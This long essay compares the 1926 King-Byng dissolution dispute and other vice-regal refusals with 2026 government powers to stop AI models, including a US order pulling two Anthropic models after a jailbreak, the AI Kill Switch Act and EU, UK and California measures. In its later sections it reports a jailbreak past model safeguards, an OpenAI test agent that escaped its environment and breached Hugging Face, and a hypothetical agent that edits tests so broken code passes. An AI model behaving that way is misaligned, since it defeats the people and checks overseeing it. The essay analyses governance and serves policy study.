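Federal precedents give the claim some support, since the only clear refusal since Confederation in 1867 was in 1926. Provincial precedents support it less. Russell lists refusals in Quebec in 1879, New Brunswick in 1883 and British Columbia in 1903, all included in Forsey's count of 51 refusals across the Commonwealth. A long run of granted requests is also ambiguous, because governors general who were free to refuse would still grant nearly all of them.

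A request from 1958 shows how hard it is to interpret a governor general's decision to grant an election. John Diefenbaker formed a Conservative minority government after the June 1957 election, and his popularity rose quickly. Forsey warned him that October that only public necessity could justify a second election within a year. Diefenbaker said he agreed, but in February he asked for one anyway, although the House had not defeated him. Governor General Vincent Massey granted it. Russell thinks Massey had no real alternative, because the Liberals had just lost office after 22 years and neither the House nor the country wanted them back so soon. Massey's decision is therefore equally consistent with the claim and with a discretionary rule.

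British precedents have the same weakness. Keith relied on the 1924 election, which King George V granted to Ramsay MacDonald, supposedly without considering whether anyone else could govern. Evatt answered that no document showed what the king had considered.

The claim that the rule is absolute has little support in what people have believed about it. Byng thought he had a choice, and King conceded in public that a refusal could be right. Russell adds that even the Quebec commentators who would restrict the Crown most would allow a refusal if the request amounted to a coup d'état.

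Elected politicians should normally decide when to hold elections, because voters can hold them responsible. That reason does not extend to a prime minister who loses an election and asks for another before the new House has met. Granting the request would defeat the purpose of electing a House. Forsey, whom Hardie Boys quotes, wrote that in this case the governor general "would have to say no".

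The absolute claim therefore fails. The weaker claim that a governor general should nearly always follow the advice easily passes all three parts of the test, but it is difficult to say what counts as an exception.

### The three Lascelles conditions

The best-known answer came from Britain. The 1950 election left the Labour government with a very small majority, and people began to ask whether King George VI could refuse its prime minister another election. Alan Lascelles, the king's private secretary, replied in a letter to *The Times* signed "Senex", Latin for "old man".

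Lascelles wrote that a prime minister could ask for a dissolution but not demand one. A wise sovereign would refuse only if satisfied on all three of these points:

1. Parliament as it stood remained "vital, viable, and capable of doing its job".
2. Holding an election would damage the country's economy.
3. The sovereign could "rely on" a replacement prime minister to command a working majority and stay in office for a reasonable time.

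The letter had no legal force in Britain or Canada. The historian Peter Hennessy reported in 1994 that the British government's internal guidance no longer included the second condition. The letter is still useful for judging Byng because Lascelles discussed his case in it. He thought the case had appeared to meet all three conditions, but that the third "proved illusory".

Whether the first condition was met is arguable. The House had been elected only eight months earlier and still had bills to pass and spending to approve. But on its last night under King, it overruled its Speaker and sat until after five in the morning without settling the censure. The House could certainly make decisions, but nobody could be confident of controlling them.

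Byng wanted to avoid another election so soon, but he gave no economic reason in his letters to King and Amery. The letters therefore do not show that he met the second condition, if it requires real damage to the economy.

The third condition is the important one. When Byng refused on 28 June, he knew that the Conservatives were the largest party and that Meighen had been saying for months that he was ready to govern. He had also seen King's government lose three votes the previous Friday night.

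But Byng also had reasons to doubt that Meighen could govern. King had told him that nobody could carry on with that House and, according to Harnish, had threatened that the chaos after his resignation would make it impossible for Meighen to govern. King was hardly impartial, but he could help cause that chaos. The law also required new ministers to stand in by-elections, so anyone could have worked out how many votes Meighen would lose by appointing a normal cabinet.

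Accounts differ on whether Byng had any promise of Progressive support when he refused. Hardie Boys puts Meighen's assurance before the refusal, while Russell puts it after King had resigned and dates a confidential memorandum from Forke, the Progressive leader, to the following day. Russell's order, in which Byng refused before he received his evidence, is more likely, since King recorded that the news of his resignation left Meighen "dumbfounded".

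Russell excuses this because King resigned on the spot and left Byng no time to ask. The excuse is only partly convincing. Byng had told King on Saturday what he would do, and King did not make the formal request until Monday. But Byng could hardly have sounded out the opposition leader that weekend without seeming to plot against a sitting prime minister.

The promises were also narrow. Forke's memorandum offered fair treatment of the new government and help with "the completion of the session's business". The informal promises to Meighen were to pass the urgent bills, vote the money and end the session. This support might have kept him in office for some weeks, but Lascelles's condition requires a working majority for a reasonable period. Byng's case looks doubtful on this point even without hindsight, and Lascelles was generous to think it had appeared sound.

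By 2 July the House had tested those promises. Meighen's government won the censure vote by ten on 29 June and survived a motion against its fiscal policy by seven on 30 June, but then lost a vote by one. Russell stresses that Bird, the Progressive who broke his pair, had dozed off and voted the wrong way when somebody woke him, and asks how Byng could have foreseen that. Byng could not have, but one mistaken vote mattered only because the majority was so thin. Forke had told King on 28 June that he doubted his party would stay united behind Meighen.

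Some people approved of the refusal before they knew how it would turn out. *Canadian Politics* (1926), an Auckland Star editorial of 29 June, held that Byng had acted "with perfect propriety". It is right to judge him this way, on the facts he had when he decided. On those facts the refusal was a reasonable gamble, but Lascelles would allow a refusal only where the sovereign can "rely" on an alternative.

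### Two refusals that held

In September 1939 Hertzog, who had pressed for the Balfour Declaration, was still prime minister of South Africa. He wanted to stay neutral in the war against Germany, while his colleague Jan Smuts wanted to fight alongside Britain. The House voted for Smuts's position by 80 to 67. Hertzog asked for an election, and Governor-General Patrick Duncan refused. Hertzog resigned, and Smuts formed a government that lasted through the war.

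The second case comes from British Columbia, where the lieutenant governor is the provincial counterpart of the governor general. The election of May 2017 gave the governing Liberals 43 of the 87 seats, the New Democratic Party (NDP) 41 and the Greens three. The NDP and the Greens signed and published an agreement that the Greens would support an NDP government on confidence votes. Premier Christy Clark met the legislature anyway and lost a confidence vote on 29 June by 44 to 42.

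Clark then asked Lieutenant Governor Judith Guichon for an election. She argued that the legislature could not work because a Speaker from the other side would leave the two sides tied. Guichon refused and invited the NDP leader, John Horgan, to form a government. A Liberal member later agreed to serve as Speaker, which eased the problem. Horgan governed for more than three years before he called an election.

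In both cases, members had voted before the Crown's representative had to decide. Duncan knew that a majority supported Smuts on the question that had split the government. Guichon had a recorded government defeat and a published agreement, so she did not need to guess what the Greens intended. Byng had seen the government lose some votes on procedure and amendments, and he had at best a private understanding that covered the rest of the session.

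The commitment of the other majority seems to have been the decisive factor. Its size mattered less than might be expected, since Horgan's government lasted even though his side had only one more seat than the Liberals. The time since the last election did not settle the matter either. Russell reports that most commentators would consider refusing only within about a year of an election, but Duncan refused some sixteen months after South Africans had last voted.

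These successes do not prove that Duncan and Guichon decided correctly, any more than Meighen's defeat proves that Byng was wrong. A Green member could have changed sides in the first month, but even then Guichon could have pointed to evidence that everyone had seen.

### The prorogation of 2008

Governor General Michaëlle Jean granted a different request on 4 December 2008, when Prime Minister Stephen Harper asked her to prorogue Parliament until late January. Harper's Conservatives had won the October election without a majority. The Liberals and the NDP had since agreed to form a coalition with the support of the Bloc Québécois. Together the three parties had enough votes to defeat the government and were preparing to do so.

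Jean published no reasons at the time, so only part of what she considered is publicly known. Harper asked her to close Parliament for 53 days, including the Christmas break, and promised to put his government before the House at the end of January. She also had the agreement among the opposition parties, which claimed a majority, and advice from Peter Hogg.

Hogg later wrote, in a passage Russell quotes, that he did not consider 1926 a close analogy. But he took it as a precedent that a governor general has a personal discretion when a prime minister's advice would stop the House from judging the government. He thought Jean was right to agree, because the House would be able to judge Harper within two or three weeks of the Christmas break. This is the closest thing to an explanation from someone involved, although it does not show how far Jean shared his reasoning.

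Scholars have disagreed about almost every part of the decision. MacDonald and Bowden denied that she had any discretion, since the House had not voted against Harper. Heard argued that the constitution required her to refuse. C. E. S. Franks and Brian Slattery held that she could have refused but was right to agree. Forsey, who died in 1991, had written that the Crown's power to refuse "such prorogation or dissolution" was the only protection against a government that abused either. He would clearly have thought she could refuse, though it is harder to say whether he would have wanted her to.

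The length of the delay probably deserves the most weight. King's dissolution would have ended the House that was about to judge him, while Harper's prorogation sent the same members home for under two months. Russell thinks Jean would certainly have refused if Harper had asked to close Parliament until the following autumn. That would give the power a limit measured in days, though no one has agreed on how many.

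The opposition's agreement was harder to assess. The Centre for Constitutional Studies points out that it is disputed whether a governor general should refuse advice because of an agreement that no vote in the House has tested. The coalition collapsed during the break, and the Liberals, under a new leader, supported the government's budget. It may always have been too weak to govern, in which case Jean was wise not to rely on it, or it may have fallen apart because the prorogation gave it time to. We therefore can't tell from the collapse whether her decision was right.

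### What is settled, and the problem of forecasts

Almost everyone agrees that the Crown can sometimes refuse an election and that refusals should be very rare. A governor general also needs a prime minister who will take responsibility for the refusal. Refusing is safest when the House has already defeated the government and shown that it will support somebody else. Russell treats 1926 as a precedent for the governor general having a choice, but not for the way Byng made it. That is the most defensible meaning of "King-Byng convention", though it gives a governor general very little guidance.

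Nobody has settled whether a pending censure alone justifies a refusal, whether an untested agreement can be used as evidence, or whether the first prime minister should return if the replacement fails. Evatt's proposal for written rules would force a legislature to answer such questions in advance, which may be one reason politicians have seldom been eager to adopt it.

Better information would help a governor general decide. Before becoming Governor-General of New Zealand, Hardie Boys studied how other countries form governments, and he described his findings in his *Harkness Henry Lecture*. In Denmark, each party leader gives the monarch written advice on who should try to form a government and publishes it straight after their meeting. In Ireland, the lower house votes on whom the president should appoint. These procedures spare the head of state subjective judgements about competing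 claims. Russell suggests that Canada adopt the Scandinavian practice of appointing an intermediary to find out what the parties intend, and argues that parties should make their promises of support in public.

A procedure of this kind would have helped Byng, since he could have learned what the Progressives were offering without approaching Meighen privately. It would not have fully solved his problem, because a vote shows only whom the House supports that day, and Lascelles's third condition depends on whether that support will last for a reasonable period. Meighen won one vote by ten and another by seven, then lost his majority two days later.

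The trigger for a stop order could have the same defect. If a law allowed an order whenever a model was likely to cause serious harm, whoever held the power would have to predict how a very large number of people would use that model. Tests could show what the model had done under particular conditions, much as a vote shows how members divided on a particular night, but the prediction would still go beyond that evidence.

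The forecast behind a stop order would also be harder to check afterwards. Byng forecast that Meighen might be able to govern, and the House proved him wrong within four days. A successful stop order prevents the events that would have tested the forecast, so an unnecessary order and one that averted a disaster could look the same. The holder's record of the evidence available at the time would matter even more than it did for Byng.

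## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two newest models, and that night the company cut off all customers' access to them. The letter was formally an export control and was not based on any law written for AI, but in effect it was an order to stop a frontier AI deployment.

### From release to withdrawal

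Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of vetted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters to block requests that might help a hacker. A source close to the company, quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that nobody had objected.

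Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a model past its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic about it. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to speak to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day.

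Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1pm giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Digital Today, citing Politico, reported that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw them within 24 hours. Anthropic did not withdraw the models.

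The letter arrived at 5:21pm. Anthropic now needed a licence before it could give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10pm it had shut off access for everyone, including Americans.

### A legal basis that came out in a leak

The government said it was concerned that people could get past Fable's safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter contained no specifics about this concern, and the government had described its evidence only verbally.

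The government did not publish the letter either. The public learned its legal basis from a leaked copy that Bloomberg published on 16 June, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts. The letter cites two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for an export if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

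Both provisions depend on something being exported, which is hard to show here. Someone who uses a model through an app sends text to the company's computers and gets text back, but the model's weights stay on those computers. The law firm briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) cites three official opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014, that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the Commerce Department already had that power.

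The government can answer that access may give away some of the technology, because a rival can put a huge number of questions to a model and train its own model on the replies. The legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026), writing in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* before the leak, thought the legal framework at least plausible on its face. The order's breadth is harder to defend, because the department used a rule about the military intelligence services of a few countries to restrict every foreign national. This fits quite well with Poole's warning about "pseudo prerogatives", which governments draw from loosely worded grants of authority.

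Much else stayed private, including the government's technical assessment and its criteria for lifting the order. As late as October, the law professor Perez (2026) wrote in *The Law of Stop* that the government had disclosed no specific national security finding.

### Anthropic's objections and its interests

Anthropic obeyed the order and objected to it the same evening. It said the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up only a few minor, already known weaknesses, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

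Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this order did not meet that description. Rozenshtein notes that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called for a power to block dangerous models, along with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", in an essay published days earlier.

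Anthropic later tested its factual claim. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including one from OpenAI, found the same weaknesses. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to show how an attacker could exploit one of the weaknesses, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it had a great deal to lose. Investors had recently valued the company at $965 billion, and it had filed to go public while racing its rival OpenAI to do the same. Bove (2026) observes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the risk of the government switching off its models at any time could hinder the share sale. A predictable legal process would therefore suit Anthropic's investors as well as the public.

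Some outside evidence supports the company. Anthropic shared the Amazon report with Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. After reading it, she told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what was in it. The central dispute was easier to check than Byng's forecast about Meighen because it concerned what existing models could do. An independent tester could have run the same requests through Fable and its competitors within days and published a summary.

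### The case for the order

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public defence of the order the day after it. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises his account. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had reported the jailbreak, and that the administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, so the administration acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had solved the problem.

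Sacks's best argument came from Anthropic's own warnings. The company had said for months that models of this class were too dangerous to release without safeguards, so officials had reason to take any way around those safeguards seriously. Their source, Amazon, was also credible, since it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had little to gain from harming it. Officials also had to decide before anyone had finished testing, and a pause would be easier to reverse than the damage from a serious attack.

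Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, said in CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order* (2026) that the administration was right to treat AI hacking abilities as a national security issue, but he worried about cutting off the people who defend important networks. An analysis from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggests that the episode was a contested safety intervention "carried out through the wrong instrument", because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. That would explain why an order about a model's safety was written in terms of nationality, but not why the government gave Anthropic so little information.

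Officials may also have had reasons they did not give Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release, while officials were unhappy that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of those approved to use Mythos. Semafor reported that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that nobody had raised this in the talks about the jailbreak.

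The two sides already distrusted each other, partly because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the order. But Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, responded to the order by celebrating the Pentagon's earlier break with the company, which made the denial less convincing.

### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. The company then trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the settlement inconvenienced users.

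On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 again. He cited "significant progress" in the talks. He also reserved the right to change the restrictions if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic was still discussing with the government which other organisations, including foreign ones, could use Mythos 5.

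Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models, report serious jailbreaks quickly and supply computing power for government research. Some of these commitments extended work it was already doing, and no statute required any of them. They may well be sensible, but Anthropic made them while the government was keeping the company's best products off the market.

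### Executive Order 14,409 and the delay of GPT-5.6

Trump had signed an executive order on frontier models on 2 June, ten days before the letter. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could show the government a new model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models were powerful enough for the framework to cover.

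Section 3(c) of Executive Order 14,409 states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence or approval for new models. That does not ban licensing, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The executive order therefore neither authorised nor prevented the June directive. Officials complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order, although the framework was voluntary and agencies had until 1 August to design it.

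Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its release. On 26 June, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 government-approved companies. OpenAI called this a short-term step in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) and said such a process should not become "the long-term default". It released the model to the public on 9 July, after more government testing.

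Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI its approval, but a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted". The official was legally correct, but the government had forced a competitor's models off the market two weeks before OpenAI's limited launch. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the executive order's voluntary route (S&P Global, 2026).

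OpenAI was as careful as the British ministers who avoided asking for a dissolution that the monarch might refuse. But those ministers knew roughly which requests would cause trouble, whereas OpenAI had no published standard to check its model against and had to find out from officials what they would accept.

### The comparison with 1926

| | King and Byng, 1926 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
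| Who acted | Byng alone | Lutnick signed, after other senior officials had conferred |
| Reasons given to the other side | In person, then in writing the next day | A general national security concern |
| Who took responsibility | Byng, and Meighen as the new prime minister | Lutnick formally, though nobody's office depended on the outcome |
| First answer from an elected body | House votes from the next day, and a defeat within four days | A committee hearing after 32 days, without a vote on the order |
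| Next public vote | About eleven weeks later | Congressional elections nearly five months later |
| How it ended | An election that returned King to office | A negotiated withdrawal after 18 days |

Byng insisted that the decision was his alone, but it is much less clear who decided in 2026. Bessent, the White House chief of staff and the national cyber director reportedly held an emergency meeting before the order, and Lutnick signed the letter. Kessler told the committee that his bureau had not sent the order to other departments for review and did not have to. He denied that the order was "based on a phone call" and said the government had made its own assessment, but when members asked who had made it, he pointed to another part of the Commerce Department.

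In both disputes, the two sides remember a private conversation differently. King and Byng disagreed about what they had settled in 1925, and Anthropic and the administration disagree about how much warning the company received and what it refused to do. A written request with reasons and a deadline would have resolved most of the 2026 disagreement. Byng also gave King one test and Amery a much broader one. In 2026 the announced reason was a jailbreak, the letter relied on foreign military intelligence, and press reports added suspicions about earlier access to Mythos. These reasons can all be true, but they call for different remedies. A better filter would fix the jailbreak but not a leak that had already happened.

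The government was also open to the complaint of unequal treatment that King made about Byng's two decisions, since it compelled one company and only made a request of its rival. It had a reasonable defence, because OpenAI had been showing it GPT-5.6 for about a month and agreed to limit the launch, but outsiders could not easily judge that defence. OpenAI itself reported that GPT-5.6 was competitive with an earlier version of Mythos on one test of hacking ability. Sacks had also accused Anthropic of employing "leftists", whereas Byng had got on well with King for years.

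The House of Commons defeated Meighen within four days in 1926, but no elected body took comparable action in 2026. Four days after the Commerce Department's letter, Senator Mike Rounds, who chaired a subcommittee on cybersecurity, told CyberScoop that he had not yet been briefed on the reasons for it.

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026), requested the evidence and asked whether other models had the same ability, what would justify lifting the order and who would decide. They wanted answers by 26 June, but the department does not appear to have replied publicly. Kessler answered questions at a hearing on 14 July, two weeks after Lutnick had withdrawn the controls. The hearing was officially about the bureau's budget, and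 members of both parties criticised how the bureau worked. Neither chamber seems to have voted on the order.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's legal authority. It dropped the case once access returned, so no judge ruled on that argument.

The delay was partly due to constitutional design. Meighen needed the confidence of the House, but an American commerce secretary does not need the confidence of Congress, and a president can veto a bill that would reverse an order. The November elections could change Congress but could not remove the administration. Even if Congress had paid close attention from the first day, it would have had no quick way to overrule Lutnick.

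The 2026 dispute ended sooner, and with less disruption than a general election. Anthropic changed its filters, its customers got the models back, and the government gained closer cooperation. But the officials who had issued the order also decided when Anthropic had done enough, and the settlement left the extent of their power as uncertain as before. In July, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, but by October, according to Perez, Congress had not enacted any federal system for stopping AI.

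## Laws and bills for stopping AI systems

The US government used an export rule to take Anthropic's models offline because Congress had never passed a law for stopping AI systems. The European Union already has such a law, and politicians in Washington, London and Sacramento have proposed others. These measures differ most in their triggers, the facts an official must find before acting.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

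Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The text that Lieu's office published, U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices. It would bind a company that offers such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses would be exempt.

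These thresholds could change, because the secretary of homeland security would have to revise the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of enactment and then every year. Congress's definition of an incident would stand, since the bill's published text gives officials no power to decide which incidents count, although Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that they would.

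Four kinds of event count as a "covered incident":

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
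- the system escapes control, which means that it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

None of them counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its flaws.

The secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The secretary could issue an order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". The order could require the company to suspend particular accounts, cut off all users, stop the model running or shut the system down, as long as the action is proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and tell users what was happening. Defying an order could cost it $20 million a day.

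The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Orders have no expiry date.

The publicity for the bill describes a wider power than the text grants. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) refers to systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", and *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes a power over models that put human life or the economy at risk. But the bill's text does not cover a model that can cause a catastrophe and has so far done nothing wrong, so officials would have to wait for an incident.

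The text also covers more than its best-known numbers suggest, because only one of the four triggers requires deaths or damage. The loss-of-control trigger has no minimum level of harm. If a company asks an AI agent to repair a program and the agent instead edits the tests so that the broken program passes, it has pursued a goal nobody intended. On a literal reading, the agent has escaped control and the secretary may issue an order, although proportionality would probably rule out anything drastic. Still, it is odd for a law to cover this agent but not a model that could help someone attack a power grid.

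The bill does mention risk when it describes what companies must be able to do. The secretary must consider requiring them to have graduated measures, such as slowing a system or disabling one ability, for use when there is evidence of a "credible risk" of an incident. Companies must also be able to suspend accounts that the secretary identifies as risky. This doesn't require them to suspend an account on request, but an impatient secretary might act as if it did. A clause like this could easily lead to Poole's "pseudo prerogatives".

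In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). House Democrats had just elected Lieu chair of their caucus, and he wanted Congress to pass the bill before the newly elected members took their seats in January.

### The British amendment

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill on protecting important computer networks. Eleven other MPs supported him, including two Conservatives. The amendment, UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), would have allowed regulations giving a secretary of state "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems running in them, rather than creating those powers directly.

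It covers any AI system available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom, or to the operators of essential services, with no threshold for cost or revenue. The secretary of state would need reasonable grounds to believe that the security or operation of a relevant network had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result was a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if it carries a "reasonable likelihood" of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

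This trigger requires that something has already gone wrong, but it also relies on a forecast, so officials need not wait for deaths. It expressly covers harm from people using an AI system as well as from a system acting by itself. The American bill is less clear about misuse, since a developer may not have intended what a criminal does with its model, but the criminal might count as an "operator" who did intend it.

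The secretary of state would have to give Parliament a report with reasons within seven days of a shutdown. The power to close a whole data centre is blunt, because the same building may run services unrelated to AI.

The House of Commons passed the bill on 16 June (UK Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*). In September, members of the House of Lords were still asking for an emergency shutdown power (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government refused, arguing that a block inside Britain would do little while the same models remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report relayed by Slashdot (*UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026).

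The government tabled its own amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as finding out how AI-related security incidents happen and preventing repeats. Elle Smith's critical opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), reads it as a very broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models, with sanctions if they refuse. Even on that reading, it is mainly a power to investigate. The Commons was still voting on changes from the Lords on 24 November (Ayes and Noes, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)*, 2026).

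### Article 93 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union is ahead of both countries. Its AI Act became law in 2024, and since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the act's rules for general-purpose models. These models can do a wide range of tasks, and they include the models behind the main chatbots. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

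Article 93 lets the Commission request three things from a company where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission may ask it to comply with its ordinary duties under the act, or to reduce a risk after an official evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU. It may also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

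Article 93 applies the "serious and substantiated concern" test to risk reduction but does not repeat it for withdrawal, the more drastic measure. Read literally, the article lets the Commission withdraw a model whenever it thinks this necessary and appropriate. EU law limits that discretion by requiring measures to be proportionate and normally giving companies a right to respond first. But Article 93 itself gives companies little guidance on when the Commission might take a model off the market.

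The process is also poorly suited to emergencies, though the right to respond has an exception for urgent cases. The Commission can open a "structured dialogue" with the company before making a request, and if the company offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The Fable dispute ended in a similar way, but without a law that described the bargaining in advance.

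### California and Amodei's proposals

Governor Gavin Newsom of California published recommendations on 18 November 2026 that include a state power to order an immediate shutdown "in an emergency". Four outside experts advised on them, and the state's emergency services office was consulted. According to the summary, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would also set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

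The summary does not define an emergency or name the official who would declare one. These omissions are tolerable in a recommendation but would be a serious fault in a statute. A shutdown power would go much further than California's current law on frontier models, which requires developers to report critical safety incidents and sets civil penalties (summarised in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

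Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Congress could limit that legislation through the FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan House bill, which as introduced would stop states from adding new obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that one of the bill's sponsors has since proposed letting states keep stricter rules. Neither version clearly settles whether a state could shut down a model.

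Anthropic's Dario Amodei has asked for government powers that would apply to his own company's models. His June essay proposed a power to block dangerous deployments, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, added a power to block risky training. The November essay also proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

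A power over training would apply before a model had any users. It is therefore closer to a licensing system than to a stop order, and would rely more on risk assessments than on incidents. Amodei opposes a general pause, so the power would depend on findings about a particular model. These outlines for legislation don't specify how dangerous a model would have to be for the power to apply.

### The July 2026 incident and the June order

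In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Roll Call, the agent combined one of OpenAI's GPT models with an unreleased model from the company. OpenAI said it had been running an internal evaluation of its models' hacking abilities.

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident, and Rozen quotes Lieu on the danger of a model that has "gone rogue". The incident made the bill newsworthy, but the published text is dated 13 July, about a week before the disclosure, so its drafters probably had other cases in mind and the bill may not cover this one.

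The first difficulty is that the bill might not have covered the models. OpenAI easily earns $500 million a year, but the bill counts revenue from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means the particular system, an unreleased model has no revenue to count. An unreleased model also fails the requirement that the company offer the system to others. The older GPT model could meet both requirements, depending on when it came out and how much it had earned.

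The incident must then fit one of the four categories. No deaths were reported, and no public estimate puts the damage near $100 million. The most plausible category is loss of control. OpenAI wanted its models to attempt hacking during the evaluation, but presumably not to hack another company, so the agent was pursuing its goal in a way nobody had intended. A lawyer for OpenAI could reply that the agent had the intended goal and only the target was wrong.

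The exclusion for testing is the largest obstacle. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside a test. The government's best answer would be that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and that Hugging Face's systems were never part of one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI was running a structured test when the breach began.

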